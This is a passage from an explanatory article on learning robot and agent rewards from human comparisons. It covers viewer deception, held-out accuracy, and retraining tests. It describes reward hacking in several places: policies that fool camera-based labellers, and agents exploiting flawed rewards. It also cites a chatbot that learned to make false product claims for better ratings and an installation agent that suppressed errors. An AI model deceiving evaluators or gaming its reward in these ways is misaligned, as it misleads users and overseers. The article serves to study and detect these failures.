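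Agreement between cameras can also mislead because, as Tu and colleagues point out, two views can agree even when neither contains the evidence. If the robot's body blocks both cameras, two matching videos provide no more evidence than one. Telling the model where a camera is helps it interpret the picture but can't recover what was hidden from that camera.

If labellers see both angles throughout training, the policy learns whatever looks good from both, including any trick that works on both. It is safer to keep one camera out of the labelling and use it only for the final videos. The policy was not trained to look good from that angle, so a pose that depends on the labellers' viewpoint will probably look wrong from it.

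### Putting measurements on the screen

OpenAI dealt with the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. It says this addressed the particular problem but gives no figures, such as how often viewers were fooled before and after.

Depth lines help viewers see something they already understand, but sensor readings are harder to use. "12 newtons" on the screen means little to a viewer who doesn't know that the cup cracks at 10, so the display must show the limit too. The display also directs viewers' attention. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's choices closely followed whichever quantity appeared on the screen, so a force gauge could lead viewers to prefer the gentler policy even when the extra force is harmless and the gentler policy keeps dropping things.

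If a sensor can measure a quantity and an engineer knows how heavily to penalize it, there is little reason to ask people about it. The engineer can subtract a penalty for torque directly in the reward. For the hand, a simulator can record whether the fingers are touching the ball, so people don't need to judge that from the video. An overlay is most useful when the importance of a reading depends on the situation. Squeezing hard is fine with a hammer but bad with an egg, and people can judge that if they can see both the object and the force.

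The learned reward needs the same information as the viewers. If viewers penalize high forces but the reward network receives only camera images, it cannot distinguish a gentle grip from a crushing one. It will instead penalize something visible that tends to accompany high force, such as a particular hand position.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analysed a version of this problem in which the software infers the hidden state from noisy observations, using an imperfect model of the environment. One part of their bound on the error in the learned reward comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more. Another part comes from errors in the inferred state, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The analysis also requires the influence of the environment's past to fade fairly quickly,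 since otherwise small errors about the state can build up over a trajectory.

### Waiting for the consequences

A fact hidden from the camera often becomes visible later. If the clip continues until the hand should have carried the ball to a bin and let go, a hand that was only hovering will have nothing to drop.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delayed judgement, although with shopping chatbots instead of robots. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't, much as a robot's state contains facts that a viewer lacks. They trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned more about how the purchase turned out. Another language model played the customer during training. Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots:

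| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The chatbots are practically equal if you look only at the first row. But one of them had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution, and customers only discovered this after buying.

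The outcomes during training were simulated, which matters for robots too, because collecting labels from real outcomes could mean breaking many cups. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. A robot's simulator could likewise run past the end of the task and show what happens when someone picks up the cup.

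Delaying judgement with a longer clip helps only if the clip shows the consequence, and it won't show a gearbox wearing out after six months. Longer clips also provide less information per frame when people label them for training, so delayed judgement suits the final vote better than the thousands of comparisons before it.

### Correcting for the viewer's belief

Developers can also change how the software interprets the viewer's answer, rather than what the viewer sees, as the other remedies do. If a viewer praises a hovering hand because they think it holds the ball, the software can credit the praise to holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this idea with the OpenAI hand, and the belief-aware training in the table of installation tasks works the same way.

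Even if the software knows the belief exactly, the answers may not settle the reward. In the invented example with $q=0.8$, let a visible failure be worth 0. From clips of covered balls, the software can learn only that

$$0.8 \times G(\text{held}) + 0.2 \times G(\text{hovering}) = 0.8$$

The true values, 1 for holding and 0 for hovering, fit this equation, but so do 0.75 for holding and 1 for hovering, which make hovering the best policy again. More votes on the same clips could not distinguish the two pairs, because a viewer with either set of values would give the same answers. If viewers are completely convinced by covered balls ($q=1$), the equation fixes the value of holding at 1 but does not constrain the value of hovering.

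Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to the return function that some step-by-step reward could produce and that average to zero under the viewer's belief, whatever clip the viewer sees. In symbols, it is $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$, where $B$ averages returns over the viewer's belief and $\Gamma$ adds up rewards into returns.

Ambiguity explains the one failure of belief-aware training in the experiments. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the answers reveal only an average value for the two. The learned reward can then assign a high value to success with errors suppressed, and the agent keeps suppressing them. Belief-aware training succeeded in the second CUDA case despite the same ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The NumPy task has no ambiguity,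 because other logs determine the values of the individual steps. Lang and colleagues also constructed an example in which a reward that fits the answers perfectly leads to a worse policy than ignoring the viewer's limitations would.

Lang and Forré assume that people judge a clip by its features, such as "ball in hand", and don't picture complete trajectories. Under this assumption, they show that the ambiguity disappears if the features viewers believe they see across all the clips can be added and subtracted to reproduce the true features of every possible trajectory. This condition can hold even if viewers are wrong about some clips.

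In one of their examples, an evaluator looks at pieces of program code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If that is the only piece with a flaw, the answers are compatible with a reward that favours security flaws. Adding one piece in which the evaluator does spot a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misreads the first piece. For the robot hand, a clip from the side that clearly shows hovering would also remove the ambiguity, by establishing that hovering is worth 0. The equation would then give 1 for holding.

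All this requires knowing what viewers believe. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the return function. But beliefs vary between people, and Dandekar and colleagues found that simple interventions can change what people believe about an agent's abilities, and so affect their preferences. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large pretrained AI model. It wouldn't have to match the viewer's concepts exactly, as long as it could represent every combination of values and answers that those concepts allow. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it is not yet clear whether this would work with real viewers.

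A few well-chosen clips from another angle would probably take less work than modeling the viewer's mind. They would show whether the hand is hovering, but someone has to suspect hovering before they know which clips to film.

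## How a flawed reward can produce a good clip

A flawed reward can produce a good clip even when the camera shows everything that matters. Some faults take longer to appear than the clip lasts. Others appear only in episodes the viewer doesn't watch. The hardest to catch never appear in the training environment, because the flawed reward and the correct one lead to the same behaviour there.

### Good play that leads nowhere

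In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents only on early synthetic labels, the agents sometimes kept rallies going endlessly without scoring.

Two seconds of such a rally look like competent play, since an excellent player also spends much of a game just returning the ball. If nobody wins a point during a clip, its true return is zero whoever is playing, so even an error-free labeller would call the two players' clips a tie. To tell the players apart, a viewer would have to watch until an excellent player would probably have scored.

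Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of winning a point, because a beginner loses many points and wins few.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept collecting labels throughout training on nine Atari games. They started their agents from recordings of an expert player and used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, each between 1.7-second clips. In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels, but they did clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

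In Pong and Breakout, the human labellers had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward, the agent sometimes did better by letting the ball drop, because the game restarts with an easy one. A clip of the restart shows a clean hit, and even good players sometimes miss, so a viewer would need to see several restarts to suspect that the agent was missing on purpose.

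In Montezuma's Revenge, a character explores a temple full of traps. The labellers punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. A short clip of a character standing safely on a ledge is hard to fault, because the character could be waiting for a trap to pass. The labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. (Labelling mistakes did some of the damage in this game. They ran at 5% to 10% across the human experiments, which hardly mattered in most of the other games.)

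This kind of fault occurred even with perfect, synthetic labels. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for air, but the agents never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which an agent that stayed down could offset by shooting more enemies. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, since 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Clips of the agents from before the air runs out show them shooting well.

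The clearest exploitation came when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their return under the learned reward rose sharply while their game score fell.

Ibarz and colleagues trace this partly to timing. The learned rewards matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000 steps, which is a little over a minute of play. For example, a learned reward model might give the reward just before the character picks up a jewel. Over a minute of normal play the totals would still match, but an agent could step towards the jewel and back indefinitely, collecting the reward each time. A two-second clip of this would show a character about to pick up a jewel.

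### High accuracy and poor policies

Longer clips would reveal most of these faults. Other faults are visible only in some episodes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) contains a good example, produced under conditions that should have favoured reward learning.

Tien and colleagues used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. To get runs of varying quality, they replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones for each task. Comparing each of 324 runs with every other gave 52,326 pairs, which a program labelled without error using the true reward. The reward network received all the information it needed to compute the true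 reward.

Tien and colleagues then measured held-out accuracy, the share of unused comparisons that the learned reward predicts correctly, on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. Finally, they trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The figures for the policies are averages over three training runs:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
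|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return, policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
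| True return, policy trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

The low success rates come from the learned reward, not from poor training. On every task, the reward gives the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so the training algorithm optimized the reward as intended.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the labelled runs, higher speed was weakly correlated with higher reward, and the network had learned this correlation. To see how such a small error can dominate the reward, suppose each step earns minus the distance to the target, plus 0.01 times the arm's speed. If the labelled runs have distances up to 2 and speeds up to 10, speed never adds more than 0.1, and the reward ranks nearly every pair correctly. But an arm that spins at a speed of 300 earns 3 for speed and loses at most 2 for distance, so it gets a higher reward than an arm resting exactly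 on the target, which earns 0.

The feeding error was about direction. Nearly all the labelled runs approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward used the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which changes from positive to negative as the spoon passes the mouth. The true reward uses the ordinary distance, which is never negative. Leaving out the other parts of the reward, such as spilled food, the two compare like this:

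| Position of the spoon | Minus the ordinary distance | Minus the signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind, past the face | −10 | +10 |

The columns are identical when the spoon is in front of the face, so comparisons of ordinary feeding attempts cannot distinguish them. Under the signed version, a spoon behind the person's head scores better than one that delivers the food.

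The itch-scratching reward contained a similar error and also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints. The robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. Scratching is hard to infer from positions and forces because the tool has to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance between contacts and not press too hard. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues gave the network an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

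Anyone who watched the trained Reacher arm would have seen within seconds what 1,770 test comparisons had missed. Video was the better test here, and it cost almost nothing once the policy existed. The feeding robot would have been harder to catch. If a successful run looks right to viewers, a single clip of it would look right six times in ten, though five random clips would all look right only 8% of the time. (The 60% is also an average, so one of the three feeding policies may well have been better than that and another worse.)

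### Why held-out accuracy missed the faults

Held-out comparisons come from the same kinds of run as the training comparisons. If hardly any run contains a fast-spinning arm, a reward can be badly wrong about spinning and lose almost no accuracy on held-out comparisons. Policy training, however, searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and a large error in a rare situation is a likely source of high scores.

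Training the reward on more comparisons did not reliably produce a better policy. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 Reacher comparisons, the reward's held-out accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%. The trained policy's true return improved from −13.3 to −11.9 but then fell to −42.7, so the most accurate reward produced the worst return. Extra data did help on the feeding task, where the success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In tests with noisy labels, Tien and colleagues found that some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy trained worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

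HalfCheetah, a running robot, was a partial exception. With the most data, its learned reward reached 99.7% accuracy and correctly gave the policy trained on the true reward a much higher return (816) than the policy trained on the learned reward (191). The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in only 33% of runs, against 86% for the other. Tien and colleagues attribute this mostly to training that failed to optimise a reasonable reward, so a viewer who saw the policy perform badly would have been wrong to conclude that the reward was bad. The true reward for this robot depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input, so it was easier to learn.

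### Labels that follow the policy

One remedy is to keep showing people the new behaviour and correcting the reward from their labels. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation lasted only when the labelling stopped. While people were still labelling, they could mark a trick down once it became common in the clips.

Tien and colleagues had less success in a preliminary test. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with older runs, added the new labels to the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the error on held-out comparisons was very low, but the policy was still poor. The tasks and training methods differed too much from those in the Atari experiments to tell which difference mattered. The Atari agents may have done better because their expert recordings kept leading them to the parts of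 the game where points are available.

In a small example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a robot in a grid should visit every square that contains tomatoes, but its initial reward also gives credit for being at a sprinkler, so the policy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. One of the methods tested collects feedback on that policy's runs, corrects the reward, trains again and repeats. The runs cover only one region of the grid, and a person labelling clips from them could answer every question correctly without seeing a tomato. The feedback therefore corrects the reward only in that region, and performance doesn't improve.

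### What newer robot studies add

Recent work with vision-language reward models mostly confirms that accuracy on held-out runs is a poor guide to what training will do.

In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues measured how often the Robometer model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Before training, the figure was 85.0%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the failure was an opening of the wrong drawer, it was only 53.9%. The overall figure looks good because such openings made up only about 17% of the failures, and Robometer beat 91.4% on the rest:

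$$0.17 \times 53.9\% + 0.83 \times 91.4\% \approx 85\%$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the overall figure would still have been 76%.

Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer openings 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32 because most failures involved little progress. Training moves a policy towards higher-scoring behaviour, so it made both outcomes more common, turning some of the fumbling into successes and some into openings of the wrong drawer.

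The effect also appeared on a real arm. After training in simulation against Robometer, the policy succeeded in 17.5% of runs, up from 10.8%, but opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. It purposefully opened a drawer in about 42% of runs, up from 19%, so viewers who give credit for opening any drawer would probably vote for the new policy. Policies trained on the simulator's own measure of completion succeeded in 20% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in only 10%. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, caused the same problem in simulation.

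Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested whether held-out results predict success on a real arm. They compared the original Robometer with four versions adapted on extra examples of failure, which came from an operator guiding the arm by hand, a robot policy's own attempts, videos of people, or simulation. They scored each version on 250 held-out episodes that people had graded, then used it to train the arm to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups.

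Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, success on the robot correlated at 0.40 with how well the reward ranked the held-out episodes and at 0.24 with how well it detected successes. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but 15 combinations are too few to rule out a useful relationship.

The held-out test did identify the worst reward. When the arm trained on the original Robometer to stack cups, its successes fell from nine in 20 trials to one in 20. Robometer had predicted about 50% progress before any cup moved, apparently because the scene already contained stacked cups. The reward during training also included a human success label, which did not prevent the drop. This qualifies the results of Tien and colleagues, in that a very low held-out score is worth taking seriously even though a high one proves little.

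Held-out evidence sometimes underestimated how well a reward would train a policy. On a failed pouring attempt that people had graded at 0.4, the original Robometer's estimate rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved. The version adapted on simulated failures gave similar predictions, yet the arm trained on it poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the arm trained on the original.

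A reward model can also miss a fault that is plain to viewers. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot runs from RoboArena. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple picking and placing, but on only 52% to 62% for tool use, which is little better than guessing. At least on the harder tasks, these models would fail the held-out test that the Reacher reward passed.

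In one of Tian and colleagues' videos, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models' scores keep rising. In another, a robot pours some of the nuts outside the plate, and the scores from at least two of the models keep rising. The researchers conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress and too little to the faults that people object to. The collision between the lid and the bowl is brief, so a clip of the last two seconds might show only the lid being set down neatly.

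### Wrong rewards that train good policies

In all the cases so far, the trained policy does something wrong that a patient viewer could see. In the small grid that Michaud and colleagues studied, the policy makes no visible mistake. Their learned reward function rewarded the agent whenever no goal block was visible, and the agent could make the block disappear only by covering it. Videos of agents trained on the learned and the true reward would therefore look the same, however many episodes a viewer watched.

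Michaud and colleagues found something similar in a real game, Seaquest. The reward they fitted depended mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen. When they removed the display, the reward's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540 points, compared with 712 for one trained with the display visible. Agents trained on the true reward did better in both conditions (934 and 1,746 points). But the 540-point agent played better than a random one, and its play did not show that its reward had been fitted to the score display.

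Many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and some of the differences are harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves their order unchanged. A less obvious harmless change is *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

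Here $\gamma$ is the discount that gives later rewards less weight. As an example, take $\gamma = 1$ and a robot that can reach its goal through room X or room Y. Let $\Phi$ be 2 at the start, 10 in X, −5 in Y and 0 at the goal:

| Route | Original rewards | Total | Changed rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | −1, −1 | −2 | 7, −11 | −4 |
| Through Y | −1, −3 | −4 | −8, 2 | −6 |

The value of $\Phi$ in the middle room is added on the way in and subtracted on the way out, so both totals fall by 2, the value of $\Phi$ at the start. The route through room X remains better by the same margin, even though the two rewards look unrelated step by step. This holds for any $\Phi$ that is zero wherever an episode can end.

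Other differences are harmless only while the best outcome is available, as with the reward that ranked opening the upper drawer above leaving the drawers alone. If a task has five possible outcomes, 24 of the 120 ways to rank them put the best outcome first. A viewer can't tell from the video whether the reward uses the correct ranking, one of the 23 wrong ones, or the correct reward with potential shaping added.

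A reward can also depend on the wrong feature when two features always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In every training comparison, the larger cube was red and the smaller one blue, so rewarding redness, size or any mixture of the two leads the arm to the same cube.

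A reward trained in the standard way ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but 54% after Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours. When the network learned from camera images instead of exact positions and sizes, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward usually favoured the small red cube over the large blue one. These results agree with what Tien and colleagues found about held-out accuracy, and they add a case where watching the policy in the training scene would not have helped either.

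Hwang and colleagues' baseline methods barely improved when comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Their own method attached a reason, "the cube is larger", to each label and trained the network to base its preference on features related to that reason. With 1,000 comparisons for each of two tasks, it ranked 82% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, compared with 60% for the same network trained without reasons. With 2,000 comparisons per task, it reached 91%. When only a quarter of the labels had reasons, it still ranked 78% correctly.

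The benefit is larger than in the off-road robot experiment by Nayak and colleagues, where reasons added little beyond a simple penalty. This is probably because the reason here named the exact feature the training scenes left ambiguous. A program also supplied every reason, and people may be less precise. If someone explained a choice with "it picked up the right cube", colour and size would be as hard to separate as before.

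## Training again and changing the environment

A researcher could not have learned from videos of the arm picking up the larger cube that its reward depended on colour. Finding faults like this requires behaviour that the original policy never shows. In the *retraining test*, the researcher looks for such behaviour by training new policies on the same reward, both in the original environment and in altered ones.

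### Running the test

Suppose the drawer-opening arm has won its vote. The researcher stops collecting labels and freezes the reward, so that nothing can correct it any more. The test then has four steps:

1. Train several new policies from scratch on the frozen reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps as before but different random seeds.
2. Let some of them train for several times as long.
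3. Change the environment, for instance by locking the middle drawer, adding an obstacle or moving the arm's starting position, and train new policies there as well.
4. Film random episodes of all the new policies and repeat the blind comparison.

In the original environment, viewers compare the new policies with the original one. In a changed environment, the original policy is a weak baseline because it never trained there. A person steering the arm by hand gives viewers a better idea of what is possible.

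The researcher should also compute each policy's return under the frozen reward, including the original policy's. Together with the vote, these returns help to show whether the reward or the training is at fault:

| How the new policies look beside the original | Their return under the frozen reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As good | Similar | The reward can teach this behaviour in this environment |
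| Worse | Lower | Training has not optimised the reward |
| Worse | As high or higher | The reward overrates what the new policies do |
| Good for some seeds, bad for others | High for the bad ones | The reward has an error that only some training runs find |
| Good at first, worse after longer training | Still rising | Longer training has found an error |

The third result is the most damaging to the reward, because behaviour that viewers reject scores at least as high as behaviour they accept. The second result may only be a false negative, so it is worth training for longer before rejecting the reward.

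The first result does not show how the reward ranks outcomes other than an open middle drawer, so the test also needs changed environments.

Returns from different environments aren't directly comparable, since a change such as locking a drawer may put the highest rewards out of reach. In the changed environment, the researcher can score the hand-steered runs with the frozen reward. If the new policies get higher returns but viewers prefer the hand-steered runs, the reward is wrong about the new situation.

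The test needs no new preference labels for training, and the extra votes take little effort to collect. Most of the time goes to training the policies. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes on a workstation to train one policy for a point that moves along a line. At that rate, testing five rewards with three seeds each takes about four hours. For the simulated humanoid, where a single round of policies took hours, the same test could take days. A real robot arm would also have to repeat the erratic movements of early training each time, so most researchers will want to train in a simulator.

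Training with more seeds makes it easier to catch errors that only some runs exploit. If one training run in five exploits an error in the reward, the chance of getting at least one such run is 49% with three seeds, 67% with five and 87% with nine. Averaging across seeds can also hide a bad run. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which policies kept training on a frozen reward model. For one seed, the predicted return climbed far above any achievable true return while true performance collapsed, but the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant. Viewers should therefore see every new policy, including any that look like accidents.

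This test is unnecessary if a policy only has to work passably in the exact environment where it trained. McKinney and colleagues point out that a researcher can then keep the policy and throw the reward away. They argue that a method used this way learns a policy, and that the reward is only a training aid. The reward matters in its own right if someone wants to use it with a stronger training algorithm or a different network. According to *DrS* (2024), a learned reward is also worth keeping because it can train a new policy when the environment's dynamics change.

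### How a policy can outperform its reward

The original arm learned from a series of rewards, with a new one after each batch of labels. The frozen reward is only the last of these. The early rewards had to guide a flailing arm towards the handle. By the end, the arm was nearly always at the handle, and most new labels compared one pull with another.

Those labels corrected the reward only in the places the arm visited. Suppose the final reward gives a high score for pressing the elbow against the cabinet. This doesn't affect the original arm, which stopped making such movements long ago. A new arm starts with random movements, soon presses its elbow against the cabinet, and may learn to stay there.

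Ibarz and colleagues found no sign in their nine Atari games that a new policy learns better when it has the finished reward from the first step instead of a changing one. Agents trained on the frozen reward did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the labels were still arriving.

### The PointMaze returns

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues published an example of the gap between a policy and its reward. In their PointMaze task, a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned two of the rewards by *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses an expert's demonstrations instead of people's comparisons. This method trains the reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while training the policy to earn a high reward by behaving more like the expert. One of the two rewards depended only on the point's state, and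 the other also depended on its actions.

They also learned a reward from comparisons, and another by fitting a network directly to the true reward's values. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives true returns, where numbers closer to zero are better. Those for new policies are averages over nine seeds:

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policies, same maze | New policies, wall moved |
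|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so viewers would have had little reason to object. But new policies trained on the same rewards in the same maze did very badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took but not for the different steps an untrained policy takes. They had favoured the adversarial method by running it five times and keeping the run with the best true return.

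The reward learned from comparisons passed both tests. With the wall moved, policies trained on it did better on average than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals for the two averages don't overlap. The learned reward was presumably easier to learn from, as the human labels were in Enduro. The result also shows that a reward can still work in a new environment where policies trained in the old one fail, since policies from the original maze would run straight into the moved wall.

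This success came under favourable conditions. The compared clips came from a broad range of behaviour, both random and expert, rather than from the runs of one improving policy. Each was five steps long, and together they covered five million steps, which makes about half a million comparisons if each clip appeared in one pair. A program supplied the labels, and no team of people could have matched it. The experiment shows that rewards learned from comparisons can train new policies well, but it doesn't show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations, because the comparisons also covered much more varied behaviour than the demonstrations did.

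Retraining also revealed an error that Gleave and colleagues had deliberately introduced. One of their hand-made rewards matched the true one except near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so a random sample of behaviour would contain little evidence of the error. New policies trained on this reward scored −30.4 in the original maze.

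### What makes retraining fail

McKinney and colleagues used comparisons alone to look for conditions that make retraining fail. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler*, because its runs supply the clips. They call a new policy trained on the frozen reward a *relearner*.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on the running robot HalfCheetah. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips in 50 rounds, making random mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward, so 50 relearners.

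With more training, the samplers (the policies trained alongside the rewards) got better, but the relearners (new policies trained on those rewards) got worse. Someone choosing between rewards by watching the samplers would have picked those from the eight-million-step runs, which were the worst for training new policies.

The labelled clips may explain this. With eight million steps, the sampler became good early on, so most of the clips showed fast running. With one million, the clips were spread more evenly from poor running to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward trained mostly on fast running learns to make fine distinctions between good runs but learns little about how a bad run becomes a good one, which an untrained policy needs. They didn't test this directly, for example by adding clips of poor running to the eight-million-step data.

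Using ten rewards per setting also makes the result more convincing. Fifty relearners trained on a single reward would have shown only how that reward behaves, and it might have been unusually bad by chance.

A second experiment shows what can happen in places the clips rarely cover. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside. McKinney and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 seeds, using either a single reward network or the average of five.

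The samplers did about equally well whether the reward came from a single network or the average of five. With the average, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Videos of the samplers would not have shown that the single-network reward was so much riskier.

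A made-up example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best cell inside the room has a learned reward of 10. No clip covers 200 of the cells outside, and their learned rewards are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of these is typically about 13.7, so the optimal policy for this reward leaves the room to collect it. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5. The highest outside reward is then about 6.1, and the agent stays inside. Averaging doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake.

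In another small grid, McKinney and colleagues found that more sampler training did not make the relearners significantly worse. They suggest that in such a simple environment, the sampler either finds the best policy for each reward, as a relearner would, or explores too little for reward learning to work. They also caution that their true rewards were simple and that fixes that work at this scale may not work on larger problems.

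*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures with rewards learned adversarially from demonstrations. New policies trained on these rewards in the original environment ended with a negative return on the four-legged Ant and stopped improving at a mediocre level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Older methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so each round in effect included a retraining test. Newer methods save computation by updating the policy only a little each time.

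Sapora and colleagues tried to recover some of the older methods' reliability more efficiently. They kept runs from all past policies as training data for the reward, so that it would retain what it had learned from early ones. They also averaged five rewards, each trained on data from a different policy, and occasionally restarted a policy from scratch during reward learning. Together with some smaller adjustments, these changes made retraining much more successful, though it was still slow on Walker and Ant. Retraining sped up when they added a learned form of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A tester who had stopped the slow runs early might have rejected a usable reward.

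### Training for longer

A reward can also pass the test at first and fail later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first released in October 2025, contains an example. Its main method starts from a flawed reward that a person wrote and adds a correction learned from comparisons. Each comparison pairs a run of the current policy with a run of a fixed reference policy, and a program labels the pair using the true reward.

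Three of the tasks were larger than the tomato grid. In a traffic simulation, the flawed reward increased with average speed, so self-driving cars blocked a motorway on-ramp to keep other vehicles out. In a pandemic simulation, the flawed reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the policy kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. In the third task, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, the flawed reward gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

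After the repairs, new policies trained from different seeds came close to the best achievable performance on all three tasks. With longer training, the traffic policies did about as well as before and the pandemic policies improved. The glucose policies got worse when they trained for substantially more steps than the method had used while learning the correction.

These results are more encouraging than the HalfCheetah ones, though they come from only three seeds per task. Three good results out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation used to find an upper bound for rare failures in clips. The repaired rewards may also have had an advantage in places that no comparison covered, because a formula written by someone who understood the task could still supply the reward there.

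The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for someone who wants to use the reward, but a tester should train them for longer, because a stronger algorithm might find in the usual number of steps a behaviour that a weaker one finds only after many more. Anyone who plans to reuse the glucose reward needs to know whether it leads to worse treatment when a policy optimises it more thoroughly.

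Longer training also makes a video comparison more informative. Viewers can compare clips of a policy halfway through training with clips of the same policy at the end. If they prefer the earlier version even though its return under the learned reward is lower, their ranking differs from the reward's, and the clips will often show why.

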